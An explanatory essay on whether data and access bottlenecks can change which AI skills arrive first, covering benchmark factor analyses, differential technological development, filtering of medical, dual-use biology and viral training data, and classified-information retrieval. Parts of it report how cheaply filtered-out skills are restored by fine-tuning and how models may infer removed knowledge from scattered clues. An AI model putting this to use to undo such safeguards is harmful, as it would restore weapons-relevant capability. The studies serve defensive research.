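# Data and access bottlenecks on AI skills, and whether they can change which skills arrive first

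## Why AI skills tend to rise together, and what could hold one back

AI models that get better at one task usually get better at most others. A new model that writes better computer code also tends to solve harder math problems and answer more chemistry questions. AI could make war less likely by helping governments negotiate and verify arms-control treaties, but it could also cause mass death by helping someone build a biological weapon. If one underlying ability drives both skills, it is unclear whether anyone can develop the first before the second.

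Some skills depend on more than general ability. However well a system reasons, it cannot work out the contents of a diplomatic cable it has never seen. A *data bottleneck* limits a skill because the examples or feedback needed to train it are scarce or withheld. An *access bottleneck* limits a skill because the system cannot reach the information, place or instrument it needs when it is used. Either kind matters only while it is the *binding constraint*, meaning the missing input that currently holds the skill back, so that more of any other input would not help. Whether bottlenecks can change the order in which skills arrive depends largely on why skills rise together.

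### Measuring the common rise

Researchers compare AI models by testing them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers or an automatic grader. For example, GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, SWE-bench Verified contains real software bugs to fix, and OSWorld contains tasks to do on a desktop computer.

One way to see the common rise is to rank models on two benchmarks and ask how well the rankings agree. A rank correlation of 1 means that both tests put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders have nothing to do with each other. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, did this for every pair in a set of benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. For pairs from the same category, such as two coding tests, the median was 0.79. For pairs from different categories, such as coding and mathematics, it was 0.68, which is barely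 lower. (One paragraph of Epoch's write-up has these last two figures the wrong way round.)

Principal component analysis looks at all the benchmarks together. It starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, usually with the columns rescaled to have the same average and spread. It then finds a weight for each benchmark so that the weighted sum of scores varies as much as possible across models. This weighted sum is the first component. Each later component is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

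A simple case shows what the resulting percentages mean. If $K$ benchmarks all correlate with one another at the same level $r$, the first component accounts for a share

$$\frac{1+(K-1)r}{K}$$

of the total variance. With unrelated benchmarks ($r=0$) the share is $1/K$, so thirty tests would give about 3 percent each. With perfectly correlated benchmarks it is 100 percent, and one number per model tells you everything.

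Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied the method to the data behind Epoch's capability index, which combines thirty-nine benchmarks. The first component, the *general capability factor*, explained about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even. Among the most heavily weighted benchmarks, they ranged from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of a research-mathematics test. To see which other components were real, Epoch compared them with the components of random data of the same shape. The second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise.

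The borderline component followed a recognisable pattern. Models tended to score high on it if they were good at operating computers and carrying out office tasks but weaker at understanding video and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, which explains the paper's odd title.

These numbers probably overstate the connection between skills. Not every model was tested on every benchmark, so Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates from the most similar models, which may strengthen the common pattern. One of the benchmarks in its correlation study also covers models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test will rank a 2025 model above a 2019 one. Rankings can differ more between benchmarks that cover a narrow span of release dates.

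### Two worlds that produce the same scores

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would explain why one dimension captures so much. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers can only improve them all together. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities that each require separate work, and developers pay for all of it because customers want models that do everything.

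In the history of AI, skills have sometimes advanced alone and sometimes together. AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go but could do nothing else. Early language models learned to predict the next word of ordinary web text and overtook specialised systems on one language task after another.

Benchmark tables can't easily show whether we are in the deep world or the contingent one. Suppose a developer releases three models, each better than the last at both chemistry and negotiation. The two sets of scores would be equally correlated whether a single ability improved (the deep world) or the developer paid two teams each time, one for each skill (the contingent world). An experiment could tell these apart if the developer stopped paying the negotiation team. If negotiation scores kept climbing anyway, the world would be deep, at least for that skill, and if they stalled,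 it would be contingent.

Released models offer only hints of this kind. Anthropic concentrated on coding and computer use, and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics, which Epoch counts as slight evidence for the contingent world. Epoch gives more weight to developers' spending on specialised training material, such as reinforcement-learning environments (simulated tasks with a grader, on which a model learns by trial and reward). Developers would have less reason to buy this material industry by industry if gains in general ability improved performance in every industry anyway. This evidence is also inconclusive, since training on one industry's tasks might improve performance on the others.

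The effect of a data bottleneck depends heavily on which world we are in. In a fully deep world, keeping specialised weapons data out of training achieves little, and so does collecting negotiation records, because a model that improves at everything else will improve at those skills too. In a contingent world, each skill needs suitable data, so a shortage can stall one skill while others advance. Data-filtering experiments, which remove a subject from the training material, test which world we are in more directly than any table of scores. Access bottlenecks apply in both worlds, because a system can lack information it needs, such as this morning's satellite image, however its skills are related.

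### How solid is the single factor?

Later work has questioned both the strength of the general capability factor and what it measures. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analyzes AI models' benchmark scores the way psychologists analyze people's scores on a set of mental tests. Across the nineteen models with scores on all five core benchmarks (general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science), one factor accounted for 90 percent of the variance. This is not directly comparable with the half that Epoch found, because one factor would account for 20 percent even if the five tests were unrelated, and a few similar written exams leave little room for other factors to appear. When Krakauer subtracted each benchmark's steady rise over time, the share fell to 77 percent, so the passage of time explains some of the common pattern but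 far from all of it.

Krakauer then grouped the models by release date. The factor explained 92 percent of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77 percent among those released from April to September 2024. His explanation is that laboratories had all been taking the same approach, training bigger models on more data, and then began to specialise. That would fit the contingent world fairly well. But each period contains only seven models, and no second factor passes his test against randomly shuffled data. The models are also at least two years older than current systems.

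Krakauer also finds signs of trade-offs between skills. After he removed the general factor, most pairs of benchmarks correlated negatively, at −0.24 on average, and he takes this to mean that gains in one skill come partly at the expense of another. This seems like weak evidence, because once the shared part of five evenly weighted scores is removed, the remainders must sum to roughly zero, and five equally variable quantities that sum to zero have an average correlation of −0.25.

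The factor may also not be an ability at all. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, Kearns (2025) concludes that the supposed general ability is largely a stand-in for model size. Kearns used a far larger sample of 4,395 models from a public leaderboard, scored on nineteen reasoning and language tasks. In a standard factor model, one dominant factor accounted for 72 percent of the variance that the tasks had in common. Models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, tended to score higher on that factor, and size explained about 47 percent of the variation in scores.

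Kearns's alternative model includes size and assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve. It replaces the dominant factor with two large ones, at 41 and 36 percent, and a smaller one at 14. But a version with the S-shaped curve and no size term splits almost identically (41, 37 and 14), so the split seems to come from rescaling the scores, not from accounting for size. The alternative model also predicted unseen tasks somewhat better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

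Even if Kearns is right about size, a developer who builds a bigger model still gets more of many skills at once, which is little comfort to someone worried about weapons. When Kearns controlled for size, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48.

A single scale fits less well when people take the same tests. Most people do nearly perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single ranking can reproduce both. A 2026 extension of Epoch's index gives every test-taker a score on four abilities: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long tasks on a computer, and the older style of question-answering. It predicts missing scores better than a one-ability version does. But only 6 percent of its score table contains data, and to get a single set of abilities from the calculation,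 its builders had to assume that human experts do at least as well as non-experts and that new releases usually improve on old ones.

The skills that benchmarks leave out may matter more for bottlenecks than the number of factors. The tests in these analyses cover tasks a person could do at a computer with material the test's maker could collect. They don't include weighing secret intelligence reports, inspecting a missile factory or keeping a cell culture alive. The high correlations therefore describe skills whose inputs developers can mostly get. A skill that requires secret information or physical work might follow the general factor closely or lag years behind it, and the correlations would be the same in either case.

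### Changing the order of arrival

*Sequencing* means trying to make a protective AI skill usable before a dangerous one. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traces the idea to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that nobody can reliably ban a feasible technology with large commercial value. Bostrom thought people could still affect how fast different technologies develop and perhaps the order in which they arrive. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies, and called this differential technological development.

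In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned the idea into a proposal for research funders and regulators. They say it is useful in practice only if people can foresee or identify what a technology will do and can change its timing relative to others. The paper concludes that both are "sometimes viable". In a forum post announcing the work, *differential technology development preprint on the concept*, Sandbrink and the other four authors say they considered the name "responsible innovation sequencing".

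Sandberg uses a historical example in *Differential Technology Development* to show why the order in which technologies arrive matters. There was no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long-range sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, the massive pandemics that followed Europeans to the Americas need not have happened, and the same technologies would have arrived in the end with far fewer deaths.

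Sandberg also reviews past attempts to control technologies. Bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when a single authority decides, and to fail when small groups can develop it cheaply and out of sight. In the 1990s the United States tried to limit the spread of strong encryption and largely failed, because computer code is easy to copy and share. With nuclear weapons, governments could not keep the general principles secret, but they could restrict raw materials, processes and key components. A trained AI model is a file, so limiting its spread is more like limiting encryption. The specialised data, secret reports and laboratories that a particular skill needs may be easier to restrict, as nuclear materials were.

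Sequencing is harder with AI because the same model may have both the protective skill and the dangerous one. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that people can still speed up protective tools, such as automated negotiation, which could search for agreements that human negotiators miss, and AI arms inspectors that both sides could trust not to leak what they see. The research group does not expect anyone to bring such a tool forward by decades, since markets will eventually produce most valuable applications. The possible gain might be weeks or a few months for the most obviously profitable applications, but it could be many months or even years for tools that face weaker commercial demand or some other obstacle.

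Forethought thinks such small gains matter because, when models improve quickly, a few months can separate quite different levels of ability. A small push could therefore change which of two skills arrives first. If a weapons skill were due in a year and a treaty-checking tool in fourteen months, speeding up the tool by three months would put it first. Forethought recommends preparing datasets and grading schemes in advance, persuading those who control computing power to use it for protective purposes, and removing obstacles to adoption such as poor interfaces. Most of this needs nobody else's permission, whereas delaying a dangerous skill may require wide agreement.

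This argument is about what could happen, and Forethought does not offer a measured case of two AI skills switching the order in which they arrive. The argument also depends on whether we live in a contingent world or a deep one. In a contingent world, good data could move a protective skill well ahead of where it would otherwise be. In a deep world, preparation can at most remove the delay between when general ability is sufficient and when a working tool exists. Removing that delay could still decide which skill arrives first if the dangerous skill faces a longer delay of its own.

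People also disagree about which technologies are protective. Nielsen points to missile shields, which look defensive, yet many analysts thought Ronald Reagan's proposed shield would make an American first strike more likely. He finds that thoughtful people often disagree about the same technology, with some calling it "obviously" defensive and others "obviously" offensive. Coordination tools are hard to classify too. Forethought warns that some could help a small clique gain and keep power, and that a tool for making binding commitments could also make extortion threats more credible.

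### Four inputs that can be missing

Saying that a skill "lacks data" can mean quite different things, and the remedies differ accordingly.

**Training data.** A model learns a skill from examples of it. The final text of a peace treaty is usually public, but the offers each side rejected and its reasons for conceding often remain in private notes or in somebody's memory. A model trained only on finished treaties therefore gets little information about how negotiators reached them. Opening archives or paying experienced diplomats to produce new examples could supply the missing data.

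An AI system may lack information it needs at the time of use. Suppose a minister asks one whether to accept a ceasefire offer. According to an intelligence report on the minister's desk, the other side is moving artillery, but the system has no permission to read the report. Its advice may be well reasoned and still wrong. More training would not help, because the system lacks *classified context*, the secret government information that bears on the decision.

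**Physical practice.** A newcomer can learn from a laboratory protocol to change the liquid around a cell culture when the cells look crowded. An experienced technician also knows what "crowded" looks like and notices when something else has gone wrong. People acquire this *tacit knowledge* by doing the work, and they cannot put all of it into words. An AI system can explain the protocol and suggest why the cells died, but a person or machine still has to handle the dish.

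**Feedback on success.** AlphaGo could learn from enormous numbers of games against itself because the rules of go determine who won as soon as a game ends. There is no comparable test for a peace agreement. It may hold for ten years and then collapse for reasons that have little to do with its wording, and nobody can repeat those years with a different clause. Developers can ask experts to score draft agreements instead, which gives a model quick feedback, but the model then learns what experts approve of, which may differ from what keeps the peace.

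## How far general ability makes up for missing training data

Data filtering is the closest thing to a controlled experiment on missing training data. Researchers train two models with the same design and the same amount of text, but leave a subject such as medicine out of one model's text. They then test both models on medicine and on other subjects. If the filtered model does worse only on medicine, the missing text is almost certainly the reason.

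Repeating the experiment at several model sizes gives evidence on whether we live in the deep world or the contingent one. As both models grow, the filtered model should catch up on medicine if whatever produces the general capability factor can substitute for medical text, and fall further behind if it can't.

### Removing medicine from a language model

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained language models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, with and without the medical material. Models this small can't do anything dangerous, so they used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They wanted to remove medicine while keeping related subjects such as biology. A small classifier, a program that labels text, identified the medical text. In one version, the researchers dropped every document it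 flagged. In another, they kept the documents and removed only the medical tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads.

To measure how much filtering hurt performance, they checked how well each model predicted the text of medical research papers. This score is called loss, and lower is better. Loss falls fairly smoothly as developers use more computing power for training, so each loss corresponds to an amount of computing power. If a filtered model trained with computing power $C$ reaches the same loss that an unfiltered model would reach with only $C_0$, the "compute slowdown" is $C/C_0$.

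After medical tokens were removed from its training data, the largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing power.

The two figures probably differ so much because medical sentences also appear in pages about other subjects, such as a news story about a war that mentions an outbreak of disease. A document filter must either remove the whole story or leave the sentence in. Models can learn a surprising amount from such short passages. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English pages, picked up some basic French from short French quotations in those pages. So when a filtered model still knows something about the removed subject, sentences the filter missed may be as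 good an explanation as general ability.

The slowdown also grew with model size. A simple model shows why this could happen. Suppose the unfiltered loss falls as $aC^{-\alpha}$ and the filtered loss falls more slowly, as $bC^{-\beta}$ with $\beta<\alpha$. Setting the two losses equal gives

$$\frac{C}{C_0}=\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/\alpha}C^{\,1-\beta/\alpha}.$$

The exponent on $C$ is positive, so the slowdown grows as developers use more computing power. If $\beta$ were half of $\alpha$, for example, using a hundred times as much computing power would multiply the slowdown by ten.

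Although the slowdown is 7,000, making up for the missing text would take far more than 7,000 times as much computing power, because the filtered model improves more slowly. With the same simple curves, it would need $(C/C_0)^{\alpha/\beta}$ times as much computing power to catch up. If $\beta$ were again half of $\alpha$, this would be 7,000 squared, or 49 million.

The exact figure of 7,000 probably involves some extrapolation. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, so computing power grew roughly with the square of model size. The smallest model used about 1/900 as much computing power as the largest. An unfiltered model that used 1/7,000 as much as the largest would be smaller than any in the comparison.

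Other tests that don't rely on this conversion support the same conclusion. The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored about as well as random guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on science and humanities questions outside biology and medicine, and removing tokens made them slightly worse at biology. The token-filtered models answered common health questions correctly ten to twenty times less often, and one filtered model wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

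### Removing dual-use biology, then putting it in the prompt

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied a case closer to the real concern: dual-use biology, meaning knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. They removed text on this subject from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter dropped every document containing two or more terms from a keyword list, which was 8 to 9 percent of all documents. A milder version used a classifier to keep some of the harmless documents that the strict filter would have dropped from the last phase of training.

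O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46 percent of the original questions right, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On the harder version the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

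The researchers then had another AI model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and asked each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well. Filtering had removed the models' knowledge of the subject but not their ability to understand text about it. This can turn a data bottleneck into an access bottleneck, because a model that can find the right document may not need to have trained on the subject.

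The test is fairly easy, though, because the researchers asked for questions that a non-expert could answer trivially after reading the abstract. Planning a long project from many technical papers is much harder than finding an answer in a paragraph, and background knowledge probably matters more for that kind of planning. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that if a model can find dangerous information with a search tool, a person could use the same tool without the model, so the model may add little.

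### Removing viruses from a protein model

The most detailed evidence comes from protein language models. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, and these models learn by filling in hidden letters in millions of such strings. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. All of them followed the design of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models, and trained for the same number of steps.

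One set of models was trained on the full collection of about 49.5 million proteins, and another on the same collection without viral proteins, which make up less than 1 percent of it. A stricter filter also removed close relatives of viral proteins in other organisms, bringing the total removed to nearly 5 percent.

One of the tests measures how well the model predicts which mutations damage a protein. Laboratories have made many altered versions of certain proteins and measured how well each version works or how stable it is. Measurements like these, of what a biological sequence does, are called *functional data*, as opposed to the sequence itself. The researchers hid the altered position from the model and compared the probability it gave to the new amino acid with the probability it gave to the original one. They ranked the mutations by this comparison and calculated the rank correlation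 with the laboratory's ranking.

Going from the smallest model to the largest, the unfiltered models gained 0.196 in rank correlation on viral proteins. The models that had seen no viral proteins gained 0.071, so they got

$$\frac{0.071}{0.196}\approx 36\%$$

of the benefit of scale. On non-viral proteins they got 99 percent of it, with gains of 0.231 against 0.232. The 36 percent is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 13 to 60, but even the top of that range is far below 99.

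The size-by-size results show the gap opening:

| Parameters | Change in rank correlation on viral mutations due to filtering | Extra loss in predicting viral proteins due to filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | +0.001 | 0.006 |
| 35 million | −0.002 | 0.019 |
| 150 million | −0.019 | 0.074 |
| 650 million | −0.068 | 0.125 |
| 3 billion | −0.124 | 0.173 |

At the smallest size, the filter made almost no difference because even the unfiltered model had learned little about viruses. The filtered models got better at viral proteins as they grew, so general learning about proteins helped somewhat, but the unfiltered models improved faster. For ranking mutations, only the differences at the two largest sizes are statistically significant.

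The effect of removing the data varied widely by virus family. It was largest for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, where filtering lowered the largest model's rank correlation by an average of 0.342 across six sets of protein measurements. These six sets account for over half of the total drop across all 31 viral sets. In nine sets from the family that includes influenza, the average drop was only 0.018. Maiwald and colleagues found that the unfiltered models were best at predicting retroviral proteins, so their performance had further to fall there. A small drop for another family doesn't necessarily mean that general ability made up for the missing data, since the unfiltered model may never have learned much from that data.

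In the two largest models, filtering also harmed predictions of fitness, meaning how well the altered protein does its job, more than predictions of stability. A likely reason is that similar chemistry keeps proteins stable in every organism, while what helps a virus multiply is more specific to viruses. Likewise, the 3-billion-parameter model lost less than three percentage points of precision when predicting which distant parts of a viral protein touch each other. General training seems to make up for missing data better when the missing subject follows the same rules as the rest of the data.

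Even closely related data was a poor substitute when the task was predicting viral sequences. When the researchers removed only some viral families from the training data of a 650-million-parameter model, the model got worse at predicting those families' sequences and hardly changed on other viruses. This fits the contingent world rather well. It also matters for proposals to restrict the most dangerous pathogen datasets, such as Biosecurity Data Levels, because restricting one family's data might do little damage to useful work on the others.

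The study has important weaknesses. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so chance differences between training runs could explain part of the pattern. ESM-2 models are also weaker on viral proteins than other protein models are. The researchers trained their models for less than a third as long as the original ESM-2, but this probably made the effect look smaller, because the gap on viral proteins was still growing when training stopped.

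### Other subjects and released models

The gap also widens outside biology and medicine. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) compared filtered and unfiltered language models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp as the removed subjects. The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models grew with size on the removed subjects and stayed small on the remaining ones.

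Their main proposal is a way to get several filtered models from a single training run. During training, they steer most of what the model learns about each sensitive subject into a separate module, which the developer can later switch off. With a module off, the model behaves much like one that never saw that subject. A developer could therefore switch off the virology module for everyone except trusted users.

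Roland and colleagues also ran an experiment in which general training made up for most of the missing data. They trained a tiny model on two million synthetic children's stories sorted into 48 topics, leaving out a few of the topics. On stories about a deadline or time limit, one of the omitted topics, the filtered model did as well as an unfiltered model that was 65 percent of the way through training. This loss of about a third is far smaller than Rathi and Radford's 7,000-fold slowdown, though the two measures differ a little. Stories about deadlines share most of their words and plots with other children's stories, whereas medicine has a large vocabulary and many facts of its own.

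Some developers of biological models already filter their data. The training data for Evo 2, a genome model, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms (including humans, other animals and plants) whose cells have a nucleus. The training data for the open version of ESM3, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins. According to Maiwald and colleagues, this exclusion made ESM3 substantially worse at predicting the effects of viral mutations but hardly affected its predictions for other proteins. The filter's effect on Evo 2 is less clear because there was no unfiltered version to compare it with. Black and colleagues found in 2025 that further training on the excluded genomes could improve some of Evo 2's viral skills.

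Comparisons between released models also suggest that size is a weak substitute for relevant data. *ViroBench* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 66 models of DNA and RNA sequences, including Evo 2, on viral tasks. The models did much worse on groups of viruses that were missing from the examples used to train them for the task, and on viruses discovered after those examples. A small model that the researchers trained on more varied species beat its much larger original version by 67.5 percent. These comparisons isolate the effect of data less well than a filtering experiment does, because released models differ in design as well as data.

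### The cost of restoring a filtered skill

Someone who has the missing data can restore the lost performance by *fine-tuning*, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised dataset. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins that the filter had removed, average performance returned to the level of the unfiltered model at every size. For the largest model, this took at most about $80 of computing for predicting viral sequences, and less for ranking mutations.

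A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. By this rule, training the largest model from scratch would have cost about 19,000 dollars at the same prices, so restoring the missing skill took less than half a percent of the computing power used in the original training.

Results for language models are similar. Earlier safeguards, which suppress knowledge after a model has learned it, typically fail after a small amount of further training. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood more than ten times as much. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing that filter would cost less than 100 dollars in computing if a suitable dataset is already available.

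Getting such a dataset may be the expensive part. The WMDP paper reports spending over 200,000 dollars on its datasets and tests, which cover other subjects as well as biology and deliberately exclude truly dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that collecting good data for fine-tuning could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require substantial help from experts, so they suspect that data could become the main obstacle. The 80-dollar figure for proteins excludes the cost of finding data. That is reasonable because most of the relevant sequences are public, but it may not be reasonable for other subjects.

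General ability therefore seems to be a poor substitute for specialised data, but it makes that data cheap to use. The models could already process text or proteins and only had to learn what was particular to the missing subject. If this is right, filtering training data mainly holds back people who can't get the removed data elsewhere, and a single leak of that data could largely undo it. The same would apply to protective skills. For example, a foreign ministry with good records of past negotiations might turn a general model into a specialist for very little money.

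The second half of this inference, that general ability lets a model learn from the data with little compute, is less certain. In the protein study, larger models improved faster from the same amount of fine-tuning, but they had a bigger gap to close, so the total compute needed to catch up rose with size. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their original training compute to catch up, whereas Maiwald and colleagues found that the share grew with model size. A cleaner test would be to train a fresh model on the withheld data alone and measure how much longer it takes to reach the same level.

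### Could a larger model work out what is missing?

All of these models are small. The largest has 6.9 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered version got half of the original WMDP-Bio questions right. Frontier models are far larger, and their developers also train them extensively to reason through hard problems. A trend that holds from 8 million to 7 billion parameters might not continue at that scale.

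Rathi and Radford warn that filtering could work better as models grow only up to some size, and then work worse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through a filter, or from a few more that it finds with a search tool.

The tests also rely heavily on factual knowledge. A model can't work out the name of a drug it has never seen, so an exam full of such facts will make missing data look very important. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering training data is more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or to go along with a harmful request. Negotiating may be partly like these behaviours. Ordinary conversation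 contains a lot of bargaining and persuasion, so a model might learn to negotiate reasonably well without seeing any diplomatic records, although it wouldn't know what was in them.

Inference from scattered evidence is a more direct challenge. A training set might never name a certain city but give its distance from dozens of others, which together are enough to identify it. Treutlein and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models can make this kind of inference, according to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025). They fine-tuned models on examples that each contained only part of the information about a hidden fact, and the models worked out the fact and used it in quite different tasks. A filter that removes every explicit statement of a dangerous fact could therefore fail if enough clues remain.

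This ability may grow with scale. In a similar earlier experiment, researchers taught a model that a fictional chatbot called Pangolin speaks German, and the model then answered in German when asked to play Pangolin. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) tested the reverse by teaching OpenAI's GPT-4o facts about several invented chatbots and then giving it sample replies. GPT-4o could infer which chatbot had written them, but only for some behaviours, and the smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of being able to do this. Both models are more than two years old, so current systems may well be better.

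These experiments fall far short of reconstructing a scientific field. The researchers planted the clues, the hidden facts were simple, and the training examples all concerned the same few facts. Dangerous knowledge may involve hundreds of details, with traces scattered among billions of unrelated documents. The protein study includes a more realistic test of the same idea. Further training on non-viral laboratory measurements, which the filter allowed, closed 63 percent of the filtered model's gap on viral mutations in one set of tests and 33 percent in another. The unfiltered model also improved with this training and stayed ahead. Related data can therefore recover a good part of a missing skill, at least when the same biology underlies both.

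Evidence from larger models is thin. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats it as an open question whether models can learn dangerous skills from harmless data, and how the answer changes with scale. It also cites a filter that proved ineffective on gpt-oss, a pair of models OpenAI released for anyone to download. The filter may have let too much through, or the models may have pieced together what was missing. Outsiders can rarely tell which, because developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much effort they put into filtering.

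How well a model can infer missing information probably depends on what traces that information leaves in the rest of its training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) examines an extreme case, models trained only on text from before a certain date. The researchers tested such models on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 and found that they were generally worse at predicting descriptions of events after their cutoff, although the test could not rule out that some later text had slipped into the training data. The drop is unsurprising, since nobody could have worked out the history of the twentieth century from the newspapers of 1913. A chemical principle that follows from other published chemistry is much easier to recover, but an unpublished measurement that nothing in the remaining data depends on is more like a future event, and even a smarter model has no way to work it out.

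## Classified information and AI advice on strategy

Most government secrets, like unpublished measurements, leave few traces in public text. Suppose a foreign minister asks a commercial model whether to propose that both sides pull their troops back from a disputed border. The model can describe earlier pullbacks, draft the proposal and list the likely objections, perhaps better than the minister's staff.

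But it can't see last night's satellite image showing the neighbour's fuel trucks moving forward. It can't read an ambassador's cable reporting that the neighbour would accept a pullback if nobody announced it before an election. The minister's own side has secrets too. The army may be unable to supply its border posts through the winter, or the prime minister may have promised an ally to keep those posts.

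### Secrets and undecided questions

Access to secret files fills gaps like these because somebody already knows the answer, but other questions don't have an answer yet. In October 1962, American spy planes found secret Soviet missiles in Cuba. A perfectly placed spy could also have reported the mood of the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and his advisers' arguments, but not how he would respond to a naval blockade, because he had not decided and his decision depended partly on what the Americans did next.

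The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, makes the difference precise. If a forecaster assigns probability $p$ to an event, the score is $(p-o)^2$, where $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

Suppose that, on public evidence, an attack is as likely as not, but the ruler has already decided. A secret report that points the right way nine times in ten lets the forecaster answer 90 or 10 percent, which lowers the expected score to

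$$0.9\times 0.1^2+0.1\times 0.9^2=0.09.$$

If the ruler's decision tomorrow is effectively a coin toss, no report can bring the expected score below 0.25. In general, if the true chance of an event is $q$ given everything anyone could know today, the best possible expected score is $q(1-q)$.

Most intentions lie between these cases. A ruler who hasn't decided still has habits, debts and a weak or strong army, and secret reporting on these can change a forecast of what the ruler will do. Secrets probably help most with hidden facts and settled plans, and less with decisions that are still far off.

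A rough figure for how much uncertainty is left comes from the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* On a set of mostly geopolitical questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the site's professional forecasters had an error score of about 0.12, which is 0.13 better than always guessing 50 percent. Perfect foresight would score 0, so 0.12 is the most that any improvement could remove. Secret information might remove some of it and better reasoning some more, but the rest comes from events that are not yet determined.

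### From reading secrets to learning from them

An official with no special access can still give a public model the news, published treaties and commercial satellite pictures, which makes the official's work broader and faster. The main thing that can leak is the question itself, since asking how a neighbouring country would react to a secret troop movement reveals the movement to the company running the model.

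Governments divide their secrets into compartments and let people into a compartment only if their job requires it, a rule known as "need to know". A public model is outside every compartment, so an official asking it for advice on strategy has to leave anything secret out of the question, which makes the answer vaguer.

The US military's GenAI.mil portal is a protected version of this arrangement that offers commercial models for unclassified work. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, August 2026) reported that xAI's and OpenAI's chatbots had joined Google's there. OpenAI's product first went through months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026).

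Governments can give a model more access by running it on their own classified networks and letting it read secret documents. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation. Software checks which documents the user may see, searches those for relevant passages, and puts the passages in the prompt for the model to use in its answer. The model's parameters don't change, so it retains nothing from the passages once they are no longer in the prompt.

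The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?* compares this to a secure room where analysts can retrieve only the data for their job. For the minister's question, such a system could supply both the satellite report and the ambassador's cable. The filtering experiment by O'Brien and colleagues suggests that reading can make up for much of the missing training data, since their models answered simple biology questions well once the relevant abstract was in the prompt.

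Secrets can still leak through saved answers, records of past questions, or a bug in the software that checks permissions. Compartments also limit what the model can do. If the ambassador's cable is in a compartment the analyst can't enter, the model will answer as if the cable did not exist.

Letting a model read documents its user isn't cleared to see is risky even if the model never quotes them. If it suddenly advises waiting until after a neighbouring country's election, the user may guess that someone close to that country's government is leaking information. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls the general problem a Catch-22, because too much data creates a security risk and too little makes the tool ineffective.

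Training a model on classified data goes further than letting it retrieve classified documents, because training changes the model's parameters. The model could learn some of what an experienced analyst knows, such as which sources exaggerate or what a missile base looks like in the days before a launch. This may not take much computing power. Maiwald and colleagues restored their protein models' missing skill for under $100 once they had the data. But training on old files addresses only the data bottleneck. The model would still need access to new documents, through retrieval, to learn what happened last night.

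The risk of leaks is also greater, because a model's parameters don't carry the labels that say who may read each document. Any user might draw out something the model learned from a file they aren't allowed to open. Fortune (2026) compares this with a company that trains a chatbot on its most sensitive files, such as a law firm's case documents or a drug company's research reports.

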